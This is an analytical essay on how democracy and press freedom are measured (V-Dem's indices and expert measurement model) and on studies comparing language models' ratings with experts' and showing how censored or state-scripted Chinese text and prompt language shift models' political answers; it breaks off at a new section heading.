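Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues (2026) concede in *V-Dem Methodology v16* that there is no consensus on what democracy means beyond a vague notion of rule by the people. They take seven principles from the scholarly literature and publish a democracy index for five of them: electoral, liberal, participatory, deliberative and egalitarian. The other four indices build on the electoral one because, they write, "we would not call a regime without elections 'democratic' in any sense".

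The electoral index combines five scores between 0 and 1, for elected officials (e), clean elections (c), freedom of association (a), suffrage (s) and freedom of expression, including the media (f):

E = ½(e × c × a × s × f) + ½(e/8 + c/4 + a/4 + s/8 + f/4)

The first half of the index multiplies the scores. It follows Sartori's view that every defining property is necessary, so a zero on any score makes the product zero. The second half is a weighted average and follows the logic of family resemblance, where strength in one respect can make up for weakness in another. If a country where only men can vote, like Switzerland before 1971, has a suffrage score of 0.5 and full marks on everything else, the product is 0.5, the weighted average is 0.94 and the index is 0.72. Coppedge and colleagues considered both approaches valid and gave them equal weight.

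### From a question about the media to a published score

Research assistants can look up some indicators, such as who has the right to vote. Others need judgement, and V-Dem tries to find at least five experts per country for each of these. For example, V-Dem asks them how fairly a country's media treat the opposition. They choose one of five levels, numbered 0 to 4, each with a written description. At 0, the media cover only the official party, have no political coverage or have no opposition to cover. At 4, they cover all newsworthy parties more or less impartially.

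Experts can still apply the same words differently. One rater's "somewhat" may be another's "mostly", as Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026) put it in *The V–Dem Measurement Model*. Their statistical model assumes that each country has a true level of freedom from media bias, z, on a continuous scale. Each expert perceives z with some error, then uses personal thresholds to convert that impression into a code. Suppose a country's z is 0.5 and two invented experts have the following thresholds.

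| Lowest value that earns a code of | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elif, who is strict | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Tomás, who is lenient | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

If both perceive the country correctly, Elif gives it a 2 and Tomás a 3. Taking a simple average of 2.5 would treat these ratings as a disagreement, although both raters place the country between 0 and 1 on the underlying scale.

Experts also make mistakes. If σ is the typical size of an expert's errors and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the probability that the expert gives code k is

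P(k) = Φ((τₖ₊₁ − z)/σ) − Φ((τₖ − z)/σ)

where τₖ is the lowest value that earns code k. With σ = 0.5, Elif gives the country a 2 with a probability of 68%. A careless colleague with the same thresholds and σ = 1.5 would do so only 26% of the time.

V-Dem has only the experts' codes, so its program estimates z, the thresholds and the errors together by finding values that would make those codes likely. If every expert rated only one country, the program could not distinguish a lenient expert from a country with fair media. V-Dem therefore asks some experts to rate a second country and many to rate anchoring vignettes. The program produces a best estimate of z with a range of uncertainty, which V-Dem also converts back to the original scale from 0 to 4. Our World in Data's *Media bias (central estimate)* (2026) republishes the best estimate for media bias. V-Dem also uses the estimate in its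 freedom of expression score, which is part of its electoral index.

This procedure corrects for strictness and carelessness but, like King and colleagues' correction, assumes that everyone is judging the same thing. The program would probably treat an expert with a different idea of media bias as unreliable and give that expert's ratings less weight.

V-Dem tries to avoid a Western view by requiring, with some exceptions, that at least three of the five experts be nationals or permanent residents of the country. But about 85% of its experts are academics, and 81% of those active in recent years used the English questionnaire. V-Dem dropped the Arabic version because hardly anyone used it. The shared concept is therefore largely one that scholars around the world have learned in English.

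### Two models from 2024

Weidmann, Faulborn and García (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes*, asked GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B V-Dem's questions. They used 53 expert-coded indicators (54 in the first version of the paper) for 171 countries in 2023. The prompt contained V-Dem's wording for the question and every answer level, and the model had to reply with a number. The exercise cost less than €150, whereas human coders would probably cost tens of thousands of euros.

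Within each country, the correlation between a model's codes and V-Dem's across the indicators averaged 0.64 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for Llama. This measures whether a model identifies a country's relative strengths, for example that its courts are better than its media, but not whether the codes are at the right level. If V-Dem's codes are 1, 2 and 3 and the model's are 2, 3 and 4, the correlation is a perfect 1, although every code is too high.

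GPT-4o's codes were 0.28 lower than V-Dem's on average, and it rated about 80% of countries too low. Llama's were 0.5 higher, and it rated 97% of countries too high. Averaging the two models' codes reduced the gap to about 0.1, but only because their errors happened to run in opposite directions.

Both models matched V-Dem almost perfectly where its experts agreed, and the gaps grew as the experts disagreed more. In the first version of the paper, Weidmann and colleagues reported that the experts' codes had an average standard deviation of around 0.25 in Switzerland and Denmark and around 1.25 in Rwanda and Libya. Disagreement was generally higher in poorer and less democratic countries. Llama tends to rate countries too high, so its small gap for Denmark may come partly from the limits of the scale, since Denmark already has top marks on most questions. Those limits can't explain GPT-4o's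 small gap, because GPT-4o tends to rate countries too low and had plenty of room to underrate Denmark.

Weidmann and colleagues also looked more closely at two countries and found that Llama's ratings were too high for El Salvador and GPT-4o's were too low for Niger. The timing of Niger's coup might explain GPT-4o's error. Soldiers overthrew the elected government in July 2023, and V-Dem averages its yearly scores over the days of the year. If GPT-4o rated only the junta, its ratings would be too low for the year as a whole even if they were correct for the junta.

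### The same questions in 2026

In *JEV versus LLMs*, Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026) repeated the test with three newer models. GPT-6 Luna is a low-cost OpenAI model, and Qwen3.8-27B is an open model. JEV is a commercial model that returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. Denney and DiGiuseppe also rescored the original answers, which gave GPT-4o a correlation of 0.63 instead of 0.64.

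| | Average correlation | Average difference from V-Dem | Same code as V-Dem, % | Same code where it had changed since 2022, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 0.68 | −0.16 | 54 | 36 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.63 | −0.09 | 52 | 38 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.59 | −0.17 | 51 | 35 |
| GPT-4o | 0.63 | −0.28 | 49 | 36 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.50 | +0.50 | 46 | 29 |

Progress since 2024 looks modest. GPT-6 Luna's ratings were closer to V-Dem's levels than GPT-4o's, but it was no better at recognising a country's strengths and weaknesses. The best current models may do considerably better, because Denney and DiGiuseppe ran GPT-6 Luna and Qwen without step-by-step reasoning, and GPT-6 Luna isn't OpenAI's strongest model. All three newer models rated countries slightly harshly, so averaging them with GPT-4o wouldn't cancel their errors as averaging with Llama did.

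Every model did much worse on the 877 codes that had changed since the previous year. The models may describe a country as it used to be, since most of their training text is older than the latest change. Or these cases may be harder for any rater. A code changes when V-Dem's estimate crosses a threshold, so many changed cases probably lie close to a threshold, where two neighbouring codes are almost equally good. Checking how often the wrong answers match the 2022 code would help to separate these explanations.

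Denney and DiGiuseppe warn that the newer models may also be recalling published scores. V-Dem published its 2023 codes in March 2024, after developers had trained GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 but before they trained the other three models. Weidmann and colleagues chose the 2023 codes to rule out recall by the older models, but this doesn't fully rule it out, because the 2022 codes were already public in March 2023 and about 90% of them stayed the same in 2023.

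Still, the models probably did not recall V-Dem's codes wholesale. Copying the 2022 codes would have matched V-Dem about 90% of the time, while the best model matched it 54% of the time. This result is also discouraging for anyone who hopes to use these models to update the dataset.

A model's stated confidence did not always reliably show which codes to trust. GPT-6 Luna gave its chosen code an average probability of 91% but agreed with V-Dem only 52% of the time. JEV's probabilities were much closer to its rate of agreement.

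### Ratings of press freedom

*The Democratic Paradox in Large Language Models' Underestimation of Press Freedom* (Loaiza, Vestrelli and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test with the World Press Freedom Index. Reporters Without Borders, a group that defends journalists, compiles this index mainly from a questionnaire it sends to experts. The researchers asked six models, none newer than early 2025, the questionnaire's 117 multiple-choice questions about 180 countries and converted the answers into scores out of 100.

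All six models rated most countries as less free than the index does, and they underrated freer countries by more. The last two columns of the table show this for a country with very little press freedom (an index score of 20) and one with a great deal (90), using the regression lines that Loaiza and colleagues fitted to each model's scores.

| | Countries underrated, % | Average gap, points | Gap at a score of 20 | Gap at a score of 90 |
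|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 97 | −17 | −10 | −23 |
| Gemini | 96 | −17 | −5 | −28 |
| Qwen | 93 | −16 | −3 | −28 |
| Falcon | 89 | −17 | +8 | −40 |
| Mistral | 87 | −12 | 0 | −23 |
| DeepSeek | 71 | −6 | +1 | −11 |

Loaiza and colleagues suggest that training text is the cause. Journalists in free countries can report on pressure from owners and politicians, and negative news spreads widely. Repressive governments suppress such reports, so training text contains a lot about the failings of the Norwegian press and little about those of the Eritrean press. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it.

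The gap may widen simply because some models can't tell countries apart very well. Such a model will give many countries middling scores, so it will underrate the freest ones the most. Falcon is the clearest example. On its line, a country with an index score of 20 gets about 28 points and one with a score of 90 gets only about 50. A model that picked answers at random would show this effect even more strongly. However, this doesn't explain why the scores are low overall.

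The V-Dem results also count somewhat against the training-text explanation. If complaints about free countries in the training text had lowered GPT-4o's ratings of them in general, it should have underrated countries like Denmark on V-Dem's questions too, and it hardly did. But only a few of V-Dem's questions concern the media, so the two results could both be right.

Five of the six models also rated their developer's home country more favourably than their other ratings would predict. DeepSeek showed the largest difference. It rated China almost 20 points above the index, although its regression line predicts almost no gap for a country with such a low score. Loaiza and colleagues suspect that both the training text and the later training on human feedback contribute to this pattern.

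### Why a model and an expert can differ

If a model gives a country a 3 for media bias and V-Dem gives it a 2, the model may lack the relevant facts, apply the scale more generously or use a different concept of bias. More text about the country would help with the first problem, and a statistical correction would help with the second. Concept mappings are meant to solve the third.

A bias towards favourable ratings is a good explanation for much of Llama's gap, because a lack of information alone should produce errors in both directions. But a model could also default to a favourable guess when its training data contains little about a country. That would explain why the gap was larger where experts disagree, since there is probably less text about those countries. GPT-4o's default guess would then be less favourable than Llama's.

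Generosity alone can't explain the results, because adding the same amount to every code would leave the correlations at 1. Missing knowledge, a different concept or random error could have lowered them, or a model might be strict about corruption and lenient about the media. Weidmann and colleagues found that in El Salvador and Niger the models did no worse on matters that are hard to observe, such as the political power of the poor, than on easy ones, such as bans on parties. This is some evidence against missing knowledge, but it comes from two countries and eight indicators. A uniform shift in the scale doesn't explain DeepSeek's rating of China either, which could reflect a lack of criticism in the training text or a different standard for China.

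So we can use the evidence to distinguish a general leaning from other explanations, but not to tell whether a model lacks knowledge or has a different concept. With vignettes, we could tell, because they supply the facts. In the invented example below, experts and three models rate the media in three fictional countries.

| | Equal airtime, but hostile coverage of the opposition | Little airtime for the opposition, but fair coverage | Equal airtime and fair coverage |
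|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Model A | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Model B | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Model C | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Model A's ratings match the experts' when it is given the facts, so any disagreement about real countries probably comes from missing knowledge. Model B rates every country one point more strictly than the experts do. Model C puts the first two countries in the opposite order, which suggests that its ratings treat bias as a lack of airtime. V-Dem already has vignettes for nearly all its expert questions, so this test would take little work to run. Weidmann and colleagues suggest going further and applying a measurement model like V-Dem's to the language models, as if each were another expert.

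All three explanations assume that the experts are right, which is disputed. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng (2024) examined more objective signs, such as whether incumbents lose elections, and found little evidence that democracy had declined worldwide over the previous decade. Experts who expect decline might rate countries too harshly, although members of the V-Dem team reject this criticism. The dispute is hard to settle because V-Dem's experts don't record the facts behind their scores. In *Improving V-Dem Coding Transparency with Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Maerz and Weidmann propose that models supply background information with references for experts to check. This seems a better use of models than replacing the experts, since a person can verify a reference more easily than a bare number.

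### One standard for every country

The best argument for a worldwide standard is that without one, governments would choose their own. Nearly every ruler claims to govern for the people, and one who jails journalists can say that the country has its own kind of democracy. With a fixed question and fixed answer levels, local journalists can show that media bias is worse than it was five years ago, or worse than in a neighboring country. Coppedge and colleagues note that international assessments use V-Dem data in ways that could affect a country's status, which is one reason V-Dem keeps its experts' names secret.

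The case against is that the standard settles in advance what democracy is. V-Dem's egalitarian index combines the electoral index E with a score for equality, Q, both between 0 and 1:

D = 0.25E¹·⁵⁸⁵ + 0.25Q + 0.5E¹·⁵⁸⁵Q

V-Dem gives 0.25 to a country with perfect equality but an electoral score of zero, however content its people are with their rulers. That is reasonable, but someone who understands democracy as *minben* would reject it. V-Dem also recognises consensus as a democratic principle but has no full index for it, because the project couldn't find a defensible way to measure it. Its deliberative principle contrasts reasoned dialogue with "solidary attachments", and many of Schaffer's villagers voted roughly according to such attachments.

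Coppedge and colleagues answer part of this objection. They offer their scheme as guidance and compare it to a Lego set, whose pieces others can rearrange. A scholar who cares mainly about fair shares can use the equality score without the electoral one. Rearranging the pieces doesn't help with ideas that V-Dem doesn't measure, but anyone can see which ones are missing.

In these studies, the prompts spelled out each question and its possible answers. But when ordinary users ask a chatbot how democratic Senegal is, they supply no definition and usually can't tell which one the model has applied. A chatbot could fix much of this problem by naming its standard. For example, it could give V-Dem's electoral score and add that the score doesn't measure consensus or mutual help.

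## Chinese text on democracy and the Chinese state

DeepSeek's generous rating of the Chinese press could mean that its training data contained little criticism of China, or that it had learned a different standard for judging the press. Chinese is a good language for studying this problem because people write it under strict censorship on the mainland and more freely in Taiwan and abroad.

### One language, two encyclopedias

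China has blocked the Chinese-language Wikipedia since 2015. Most mainland readers instead use Baidu Baike, an online encyclopedia that had 16 times as many entries as the Chinese Wikipedia in 2019. It reviews every edit before publication and makes editors register under their real names. For pages on national leaders and other sensitive subjects, it accepts only government media as sources, such as the Communist Party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*.

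Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, examined how this affects word embeddings. They used embeddings that other researchers had trained on the two encyclopedias with the same algorithm, so only the text differed. These embeddings were of an older kind, with one list of 300 numbers for each word whatever its context. The comparison had four steps:

1. Choose words for each concept. For democracy, native speakers started from *minzhu*, took the 50 nearest words in each set of embeddings and kept those with a similar or narrower meaning. This gave 15 terms, including "multi-party system" and "democratic rights".
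2. Choose words to compare them with. One list had 16 words for stability and prosperity and 16 for chaos and decline, because party propaganda contrasts a stable China with chaotic Western democracies. A second, broader list came from a dictionary of positive and negative words.
3. Score each term t by its average cosine similarity to the positive words P minus its average similarity to the negative words N: s(t) = mean cos(t, P) − mean cos(t, N).
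4. Subtract the average score in the Wikipedia embeddings from the average in the Baidu embeddings, and divide by the standard deviation of the scores.

For example, suppose "multi-party system" has an average similarity of 0.30 to the stability words and 0.20 to the chaos words on Wikipedia, but 0.22 and 0.26 on Baidu Baike. Its score is then 0.10 on Wikipedia and −0.04 on Baidu Baike. In the results below, negative numbers mean the Baidu embeddings are less favourable.

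| Concept | Stability or chaos | Positive or negative in general |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| Freedom | −0.62 | 0.06 |
| Elections | −0.27 | −0.33 |
| Protest | −0.66 | −0.09 |
| Social control | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Communist Party | 1.05 | 1.39 |

A difference of 0.5 is usually considered medium and 0.8 large. The Baidu embeddings are less favourable than Wikipedia's to democracy on both lists, but to freedom only on the first. This may be because the terms for freedom include "free market" and "marital autonomy" as well as "freedom of the press", and mainland writers can safely praise the first two. Embeddings trained on the *People's Daily* are also less favourable than Wikipedia's to both democracy (−0.97) and freedom (−0.51) on the general list.

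Yang and Roberts then tested whether the difference affects a program that uses the embeddings. They labelled about 5,000 Chinese news headlines by hand as positive, negative or neutral, and trained classifiers on the positive and negative ones. The classifiers all used the same headlines and labels, but each used word embeddings from only one of the two encyclopedias. They tested the classifiers on headlines from Google News that contained words from their concept lists.

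Overall accuracy was nearly the same, at 83% with Baidu embeddings and 82% with Wikipedia embeddings for the best type of classifier, but the errors differed. With Baidu embeddings, the classifiers tended to rate headlines about freedom, democracy and protest more negatively. One labelled "Tsai Ing-wen: Hope Hong Kong Can Enjoy Democracy as Taiwan Does" as negative, although the human label was positive. With Wikipedia embeddings, the same type of classifier wrongly labelled a headline blaming freedom for "cancel culture" as positive. The effect was smallest in the most accurate type of classifier, where the estimate for freedom was about a third of that in the simplest type. Checking only overall accuracy would have missed the effect in every type.

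Yang and Roberts say they can't isolate censorship from other differences between the encyclopedias. One such difference is their editors. Because of the block, Wikipedia depends heavily on editors in Taiwan, Hong Kong and elsewhere, and for a Taiwanese editor *minzhu* is the name of the political system they live under. The comparison therefore controls for language but not for the editors' political community.

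Embeddings also combine what writers mean by a word with what they think of the thing it names, so "democracy" can be associated with chaos without having a different meaning. A writer who argues that competitive elections cause disorder may mean exactly what an American means by democracy and simply dislike it.

### State-scripted text in training data

Chinese newspapers, including commercial ones, sometimes print articles that central government bodies have scripted. In *State media control influences large language models*, published in *Nature* in May 2026, Waight, Yang and colleagues used six studies to trace the influence of such text on language models. They collected 530,694 scripted articles and another 198,872 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They call both kinds "state-coordinated media".

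The first study searched for this material in CulturaX, an open training dataset that is derived from Common Crawl and contains about 189 million Chinese documents. The study counted two documents as a match if their five-word sequences had a cosine similarity of at least 0.2. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs just above that threshold. One judged that 86% of the pairs involved copying, and the other judged that 95% did.

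About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. The share ranged from 3% to 24% among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, but was close to the overall rate among those that mention football or the weather. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. Most of the text had spread to other sites, so a developer who excluded only official websites would fail to remove it.

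Waight and colleagues also report that the matches outnumber documents from Chinese Wikipedia by 41 to 1. This comparison is uneven because they counted state text wherever it appeared but Wikipedia text only on Wikipedia's own site. When they searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, the ratio was 12 to 1.

Developers of commercial models don't publish their training data, so the second study looked for traces of it in the models' output. The researchers picked out 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of state-coordinated media and a similar number typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave five commercial models the first half of each phrase and checked whether the model completed it almost exactly. The models did so for 3% to nearly 10% of the state media phrases, at least as often as for the phrases from other web pages. This is good evidence that the models were trained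 on such text, but it doesn't show how much of it was in the training data or whether it affected their answers.

The third study tested the effect directly by giving an open model more text to learn from. Llama 2 had seen very little Chinese, so the researchers continued its basic training with up to 64,000 Chinese documents of one of three kinds:

- scripted news;
- other news from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted articles by topic, year and length;
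- ordinary web pages that didn't match state-coordinated media.

They then gave every version the same English-language training in answering questions, asked each one 144 questions about Chinese politics, and used GPT-4o to compare the answers with those of a model that had not been trained on any of the documents.

After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the government almost 80% of the time. All three kinds of text had some effect, but scripted news had the strongest. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on ordinary web pages both answered yes. The version trained on other state-controlled news answered no and described a hybrid system. The version trained on scripted news answered that "China is a democratic country" and that its system reflects "people's democracy".

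This is the only one of the six studies that changed a model's training text, so it gives the most direct causal evidence. It shows that scripted news can shift a model's answers, and that the subject matter alone doesn't explain the shift. It doesn't show how far such text has shifted commercial models. Llama 2 was trained on the new documents at the end of its basic training, when text tends to have more influence. The 80% figure is also based only on which answer was more favourable, not by how much.

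### The same question in Chinese and English

If state text influences commercial models mainly through Chinese, their answers should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, Waight and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages, then translated the answers so that the nine research assistants comparing each pair couldn't tell which language an answer had come from. For 70 questions about China, the assistants rated the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable 75.3% of the time. For 191 questions about other subjects, they did so 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance.

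The researchers repeated the test with 828 questions about six countries, using language models to judge the answers. On questions about China, the answer to the Chinese prompt was more favourable in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. Several models also described Russia and North Korea more favourably in Chinese, but the results for Britain and the United States showed no clear pattern.

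The fifth study used questions people had asked that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, 822 from conversations with ChatGPT and 130 from Chinese question-and-answer sites, and found the same result. Both studies show that the language of the prompt changes the answer, because the questions differed only in language. They don't show why, since English and Chinese training text differ in many ways besides state control.

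These models are now old, but *Model Audit*, a page on the project's website, reports a repeat of the fourth study with nine newer ones, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All nine were more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions when prompted in Chinese than in English. The difference was fairly small for DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose answer to the Chinese prompt was judged more favourable in 59% of comparisons on questions about China. Its English answers were already very favourable, and it used the official phrase "whole-process people's democracy" in English too, so the small difference doesn't make it the most balanced model.

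A gap between languages can't reveal a bias that is present in both. *Cross-Model Audit* therefore also compares different models' answers in the same language and gives each model a strength for each country. If two models have strengths a and b, the probability that a judge finds the first one's answer more favourable is

P = a / (a + b)

On questions about China, DeepSeek V4 Pro's odds were about 40 times those of the average model, which means it would win about 98% of comparisons with that model. The comparisons exclude questions that a model refused to answer in either language, which made up more than a fifth of the total for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

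Ozerov (2026, *How pro-China are Chinese models?*) tested Chinese models for the firm Vals AI and found that some do criticise the government. When asked in English whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash began its answer with "Yes" and cited the United Nations.

### World leaders and disputed issues

Other researchers have compared the two languages on a wider range of subjects. In *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2025) asked eight models 39 questions about each of 197 national leaders, such as whether they approve of the leader's handling of the economy. They converted the answers to a score from −1 to 1 and used V-Dem's regime classification to sort the leaders into democratic and authoritarian.

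Every model rated democratic leaders higher on average than authoritarian leaders in English, but the gap was smaller in Chinese for six of the eight models. It fell from 0.18 to 0.05 for DeepSeek V3 and from 0.15 to 0.10 for GPT-4o. Piedrahita and colleagues suggest that the Chinese answers may reflect state-aligned text or effects of translation.

Part of the change seems to be a general tendency to give more favorable answers in Chinese. All eight models rated authoritarian leaders higher in Chinese, but six of them also rated democratic leaders higher. Ratings from Ministral, a small French model, rose by 0.48 for authoritarian leaders and 0.34 for democratic ones. Influence from the Chinese state doesn't obviously explain why a model would rate democratic leaders around the world higher. But a general tendency is a poor explanation for the fourth study by Waight and colleagues, because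 GPT-3.5 showed hardly any difference on subjects other than China.

In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) asked four models to write letters, reports, stories and other texts about 60 political issues. Half of the issues came from American news about China and half from Chinese news about the United States. Each model received 36,000 prompts, half in English and half in Chinese, and another model labelled the stance of each text. The table shows the results for the issues from American news.

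| Texts on China-related issues, % | English, favourable | English, critical | Chinese, favourable | Chinese, critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 11 | 33 | 31 | 18 |
| Llama 3.3 | 12 | 40 | 22 | 33 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16 | 34 | 38 | 15 |
| Qwen3 | 13 | 27 | 39 | 11 |

All four models were more favourable in Chinese than in English. In English, even the two Chinese models wrote about twice as many critical texts as favourable ones. On these issues, the prompt language often mattered more than the developer's nationality.

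Lim and Röttger also conclude that English prompts favour the United States and Chinese prompts disfavour it. The totals for the other 30 issues support this only for the Chinese models. DeepSeek-V3's share of critical texts rose from 19% in English to 30% in Chinese, but GPT-4o-mini's fell slightly and it wrote favourable texts more often. The totals are hard to interpret because some of these issues are about China, such as the role of giant pandas in diplomacy. A favourable text about pandas doesn't favour the United States. On issues that are clearly about American policy, such as Taiwan and the South China Sea, the models were more critical of the United States in Chinese.

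### Press freedom in 37 countries

In their sixth study, Waight and colleagues looked for the same pattern outside China. They chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their main language, so that local media are probably a large source of text in that language. They asked four models roughly 134 questions per country, in English and in the local language, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index.

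The less free a country's press, the more often the local-language answer was more favourable than the English one. In countries with the freest press, the two answers were about equally favourable or the local one was less so. The pattern was largely the same when the researchers compared local-language answers with Spanish or Chinese ones instead. The team reports a similar result for GPT-5.5 in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, with Turkmenistan and Vietnam as examples.

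This study is correlational. Countries with little press freedom differ from free ones in many other ways, including wealth and the amount of text online, and a model trained on little Turkmen text might produce bland praise whatever the subject. Waight and colleagues tested that possibility by asking about China and the United States in the same languages. The pattern didn't appear in those answers, so bland praise for everything can't be the cause. But local text may be favourable for reasons unrelated to censorship, such as national pride, which the study can't rule out.

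Waight and colleagues accept that each of their six studies could be explained in other ways, but argue that state control of the media best explains all six together. That seems right about the direction of the effect, but its size in commercial models remains unknown because nobody outside the companies can retrain them without the state text. The influence also needn't be deliberate, and the team says it has no evidence that governments set out to influence language models.

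### A different concept or selected text

When a model calls China a democracy in Chinese but not in English, it may be applying a concept of democracy that people in China hold, or repeating text that the government selected. Only the first would count as successful ontology-level adaptation.

The Chinese government describes its system as a different kind of democracy. The State Council, China's cabinet, explained this view in a December 2021 white paper, *China: Democracy That Works*. It describes a "whole-process people's democracy" in which citizens take part in elections, consultation, decision-making, administration and oversight under the leadership of the Communist Party. Citizens directly elect deputies to county and township congresses, which choose deputies at the next level up. According to the white paper, a democracy should be judged by whether it solves people's problems,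 and a country's own people should judge whether it is democratic. The paper also criticises systems that involve citizens only on election day.

*Minzhu* (democracy), as Chinese Communist Party documents use the word, is a definite concept with its own institutions, and a model needs it to understand Chinese politics. A model that took the word to mean competition between parties would misread those documents. The concept also has roots much older than today's censorship. Surveys on *minben* suggest that many people in mainland China think of democracy as government that looks after them, and a model that ignored this would impose a foreign definition on them.

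There are stronger reasons to think that selected text explains much of what the audits measured. Few of their questions are about what democracy is. Of the 828 questions in the fourth study, 234 were about leaders, 504 about institutions and 90 about countries as a whole. A different concept of democracy wouldn't by itself lead a model to describe Xi Jinping or North Korea's government more favorably. Confucian ideas also can't explain why the language gap is related to press freedom in countries as different as Turkmenistan and Vietnam. In the training experiment, scripted news had a stronger effect than other news on the same topics from the same media system, although both come from the same culture.

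The two explanations can both be true, because governments create concepts. Children who learn the official meaning of *minzhu* at school may use it sincerely as adults, even if that meaning began as propaganda. A model can't distinguish their text from that of people who use the term out of caution.

Researchers could at least separate the meaning of the word from favour towards the Chinese state by asking models about invented countries as well as China. The table gives made-up ratings, from 0 to 10, of how democratic three countries are.

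| | Competitive elections, poor services | No elections, responsive government | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Chinese, different concept | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Chinese, same concept but favourable to China | 7 | 3 | 7 |

In the second row, the model judges every country by a standard different from the English one, while in the third it keeps the English standard but makes an exception for China. None of the audits included a test to distinguish these cases. Such a test would show whether the concept differs, but not whether the model learned it from ordinary speakers or from scripted news.

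Comparing the two Chinese scripts could help answer the second question, since the mainland uses simplified characters and Taiwan uses traditional ones. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1*, asked two models 1,200 questions in both scripts and in English. But the comparison is imperfect, because training on text in one script can affect answers in the other. When Waight and colleagues trained Llama 2 on scripted news in simplified characters, its answers in traditional characters also became more favourable to Beijing, and the shift was larger than in most other languages they tried.

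### English text also carries interests

One objection to all these comparisons is that they treat English as neutral. American and British media have owners, advertisers and governments with their own interests, and they report on China partly as a rival. A gap between the languages shows that the answers differ, but not which one is skewed. If the fair score for a Chinese institution were 5 out of 10, a model that gave it 5 in Chinese and 2 in English would show the same gap as one that gave it 8 in Chinese and 5 in English.

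The measures can have the same problem. Ozerov counts an answer as leaning towards China if, among other things, it describes the government positively "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective". Lim and Röttger took their China-related issues from American newsrooms, which cover subjects like cyber-espionage and the fentanyl trade more readily than falling poverty. The models' critical English texts on these subjects may partly reflect that selection.

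This objection rules out using the English answer as the standard of truth, but it doesn't make the two bodies of text equivalent. English text includes a great deal of criticism of the American and British governments, much of it by American and British writers, and no authority can remove an event from all of it. When Yang and Roberts tried to create a Baidu Baike entry on the protests of June 1989, the site returned an error message. A reader can usually find the other side of an argument in English text, and a model's English training data usually includes it too. State control of the media is meant to keep opposing arguments out. The results with Spanish as the reference language also suggest that the pattern across countries isn't just a product of Anglo-American views.

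### Why matching local usage isn't enough

A natural test of ontology-level adaptation is to collect local text and check whether the model uses words in the same way. This would be reasonable for *demokaraasi*, because Senegalese speakers can speak freely about their politics and Schaffer could ask them what they meant. In mainland China, where political speech is restricted, a model trained only on the *People's Daily* might do very well on this test, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's use of the official phrase in English answers would count as a success.

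The trouble is that published usage isn't the same as usage. Let p be the share of people who use *minzhu* in the official sense, and let r be the chance that any other use gets published, relative to the official one. If everyone writes equally often, the official sense makes up this share of published text:

q = p / (p + (1 − p)r)

| Share of people who use the official sense (p) | Relative chance of publishing another sense (r) | Official share of published text (q) |
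|---|---|---|
| 94% | 1 | 94% |
| 60% | 0.1 | 94% |
| 13% | 0.01 | 94% |

The published text is the same in all three invented countries, so neither a model trained on it nor a test built from it can distinguish between the countries. More text of the same kind wouldn't help, and mass-producing scripted articles would further increase the official share of the text.

Mainland Chinese writers have also used *minzhu* (democracy) in other ways. In 1978, Wei Jingsheng put up a poster on Beijing's Democracy Wall demanding democracy as a "fifth modernization", and he spent most of the next two decades in prison. Thirty years later, the manifesto Charter 08 used *minzhu* for a system with competitive elections and a separation of powers. One of its drafters, Liu Xiaobo, received an 11-year prison sentence. A model that left out these writers' meaning would also misrepresent local usage.

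Censorship often leaves little text about a subject rather than hostile text. Yang and Roberts expected people whom the party denounces, including Wei and Liu, to have more negative associations on Baidu Baike than on Wikipedia. When measured with the general list of positive and negative words, their associations were if anything more positive on Baidu Baike, likely because it contains so little about them. Although Wikipedia is far smaller, it has more pages linking to two-thirds of these people. Testing only for negative words would miss this kind of censorship.

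Having local reviewers check the answers solves only part of the problem, since people on the mainland may be as careful in a review as in print. Taiwanese reviewers can speak freely but live under a different system. A better test would include sources that censors didn't select, such as banned writing, interviews with emigrants and anonymous surveys. It would also check whether the model's answers make clear who uses a word in which sense. If the question, asked in Chinese, is whether China is a democracy, the answer could be that the government calls it one because of consultation and results, that Charter 08 demanded competitive elections, and that censorship makes it hard to know how many people hold either view.

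## How the language of training and of the prompt changes a model's concepts

A model's concepts can depend on both the language of its training text and the language of the prompt. When researchers switched their questions about China from English to Chinese, for example, the answers changed. The two effects are hard to separate in commercial models, which outsiders can't retrain.

### Adding a language to the training text

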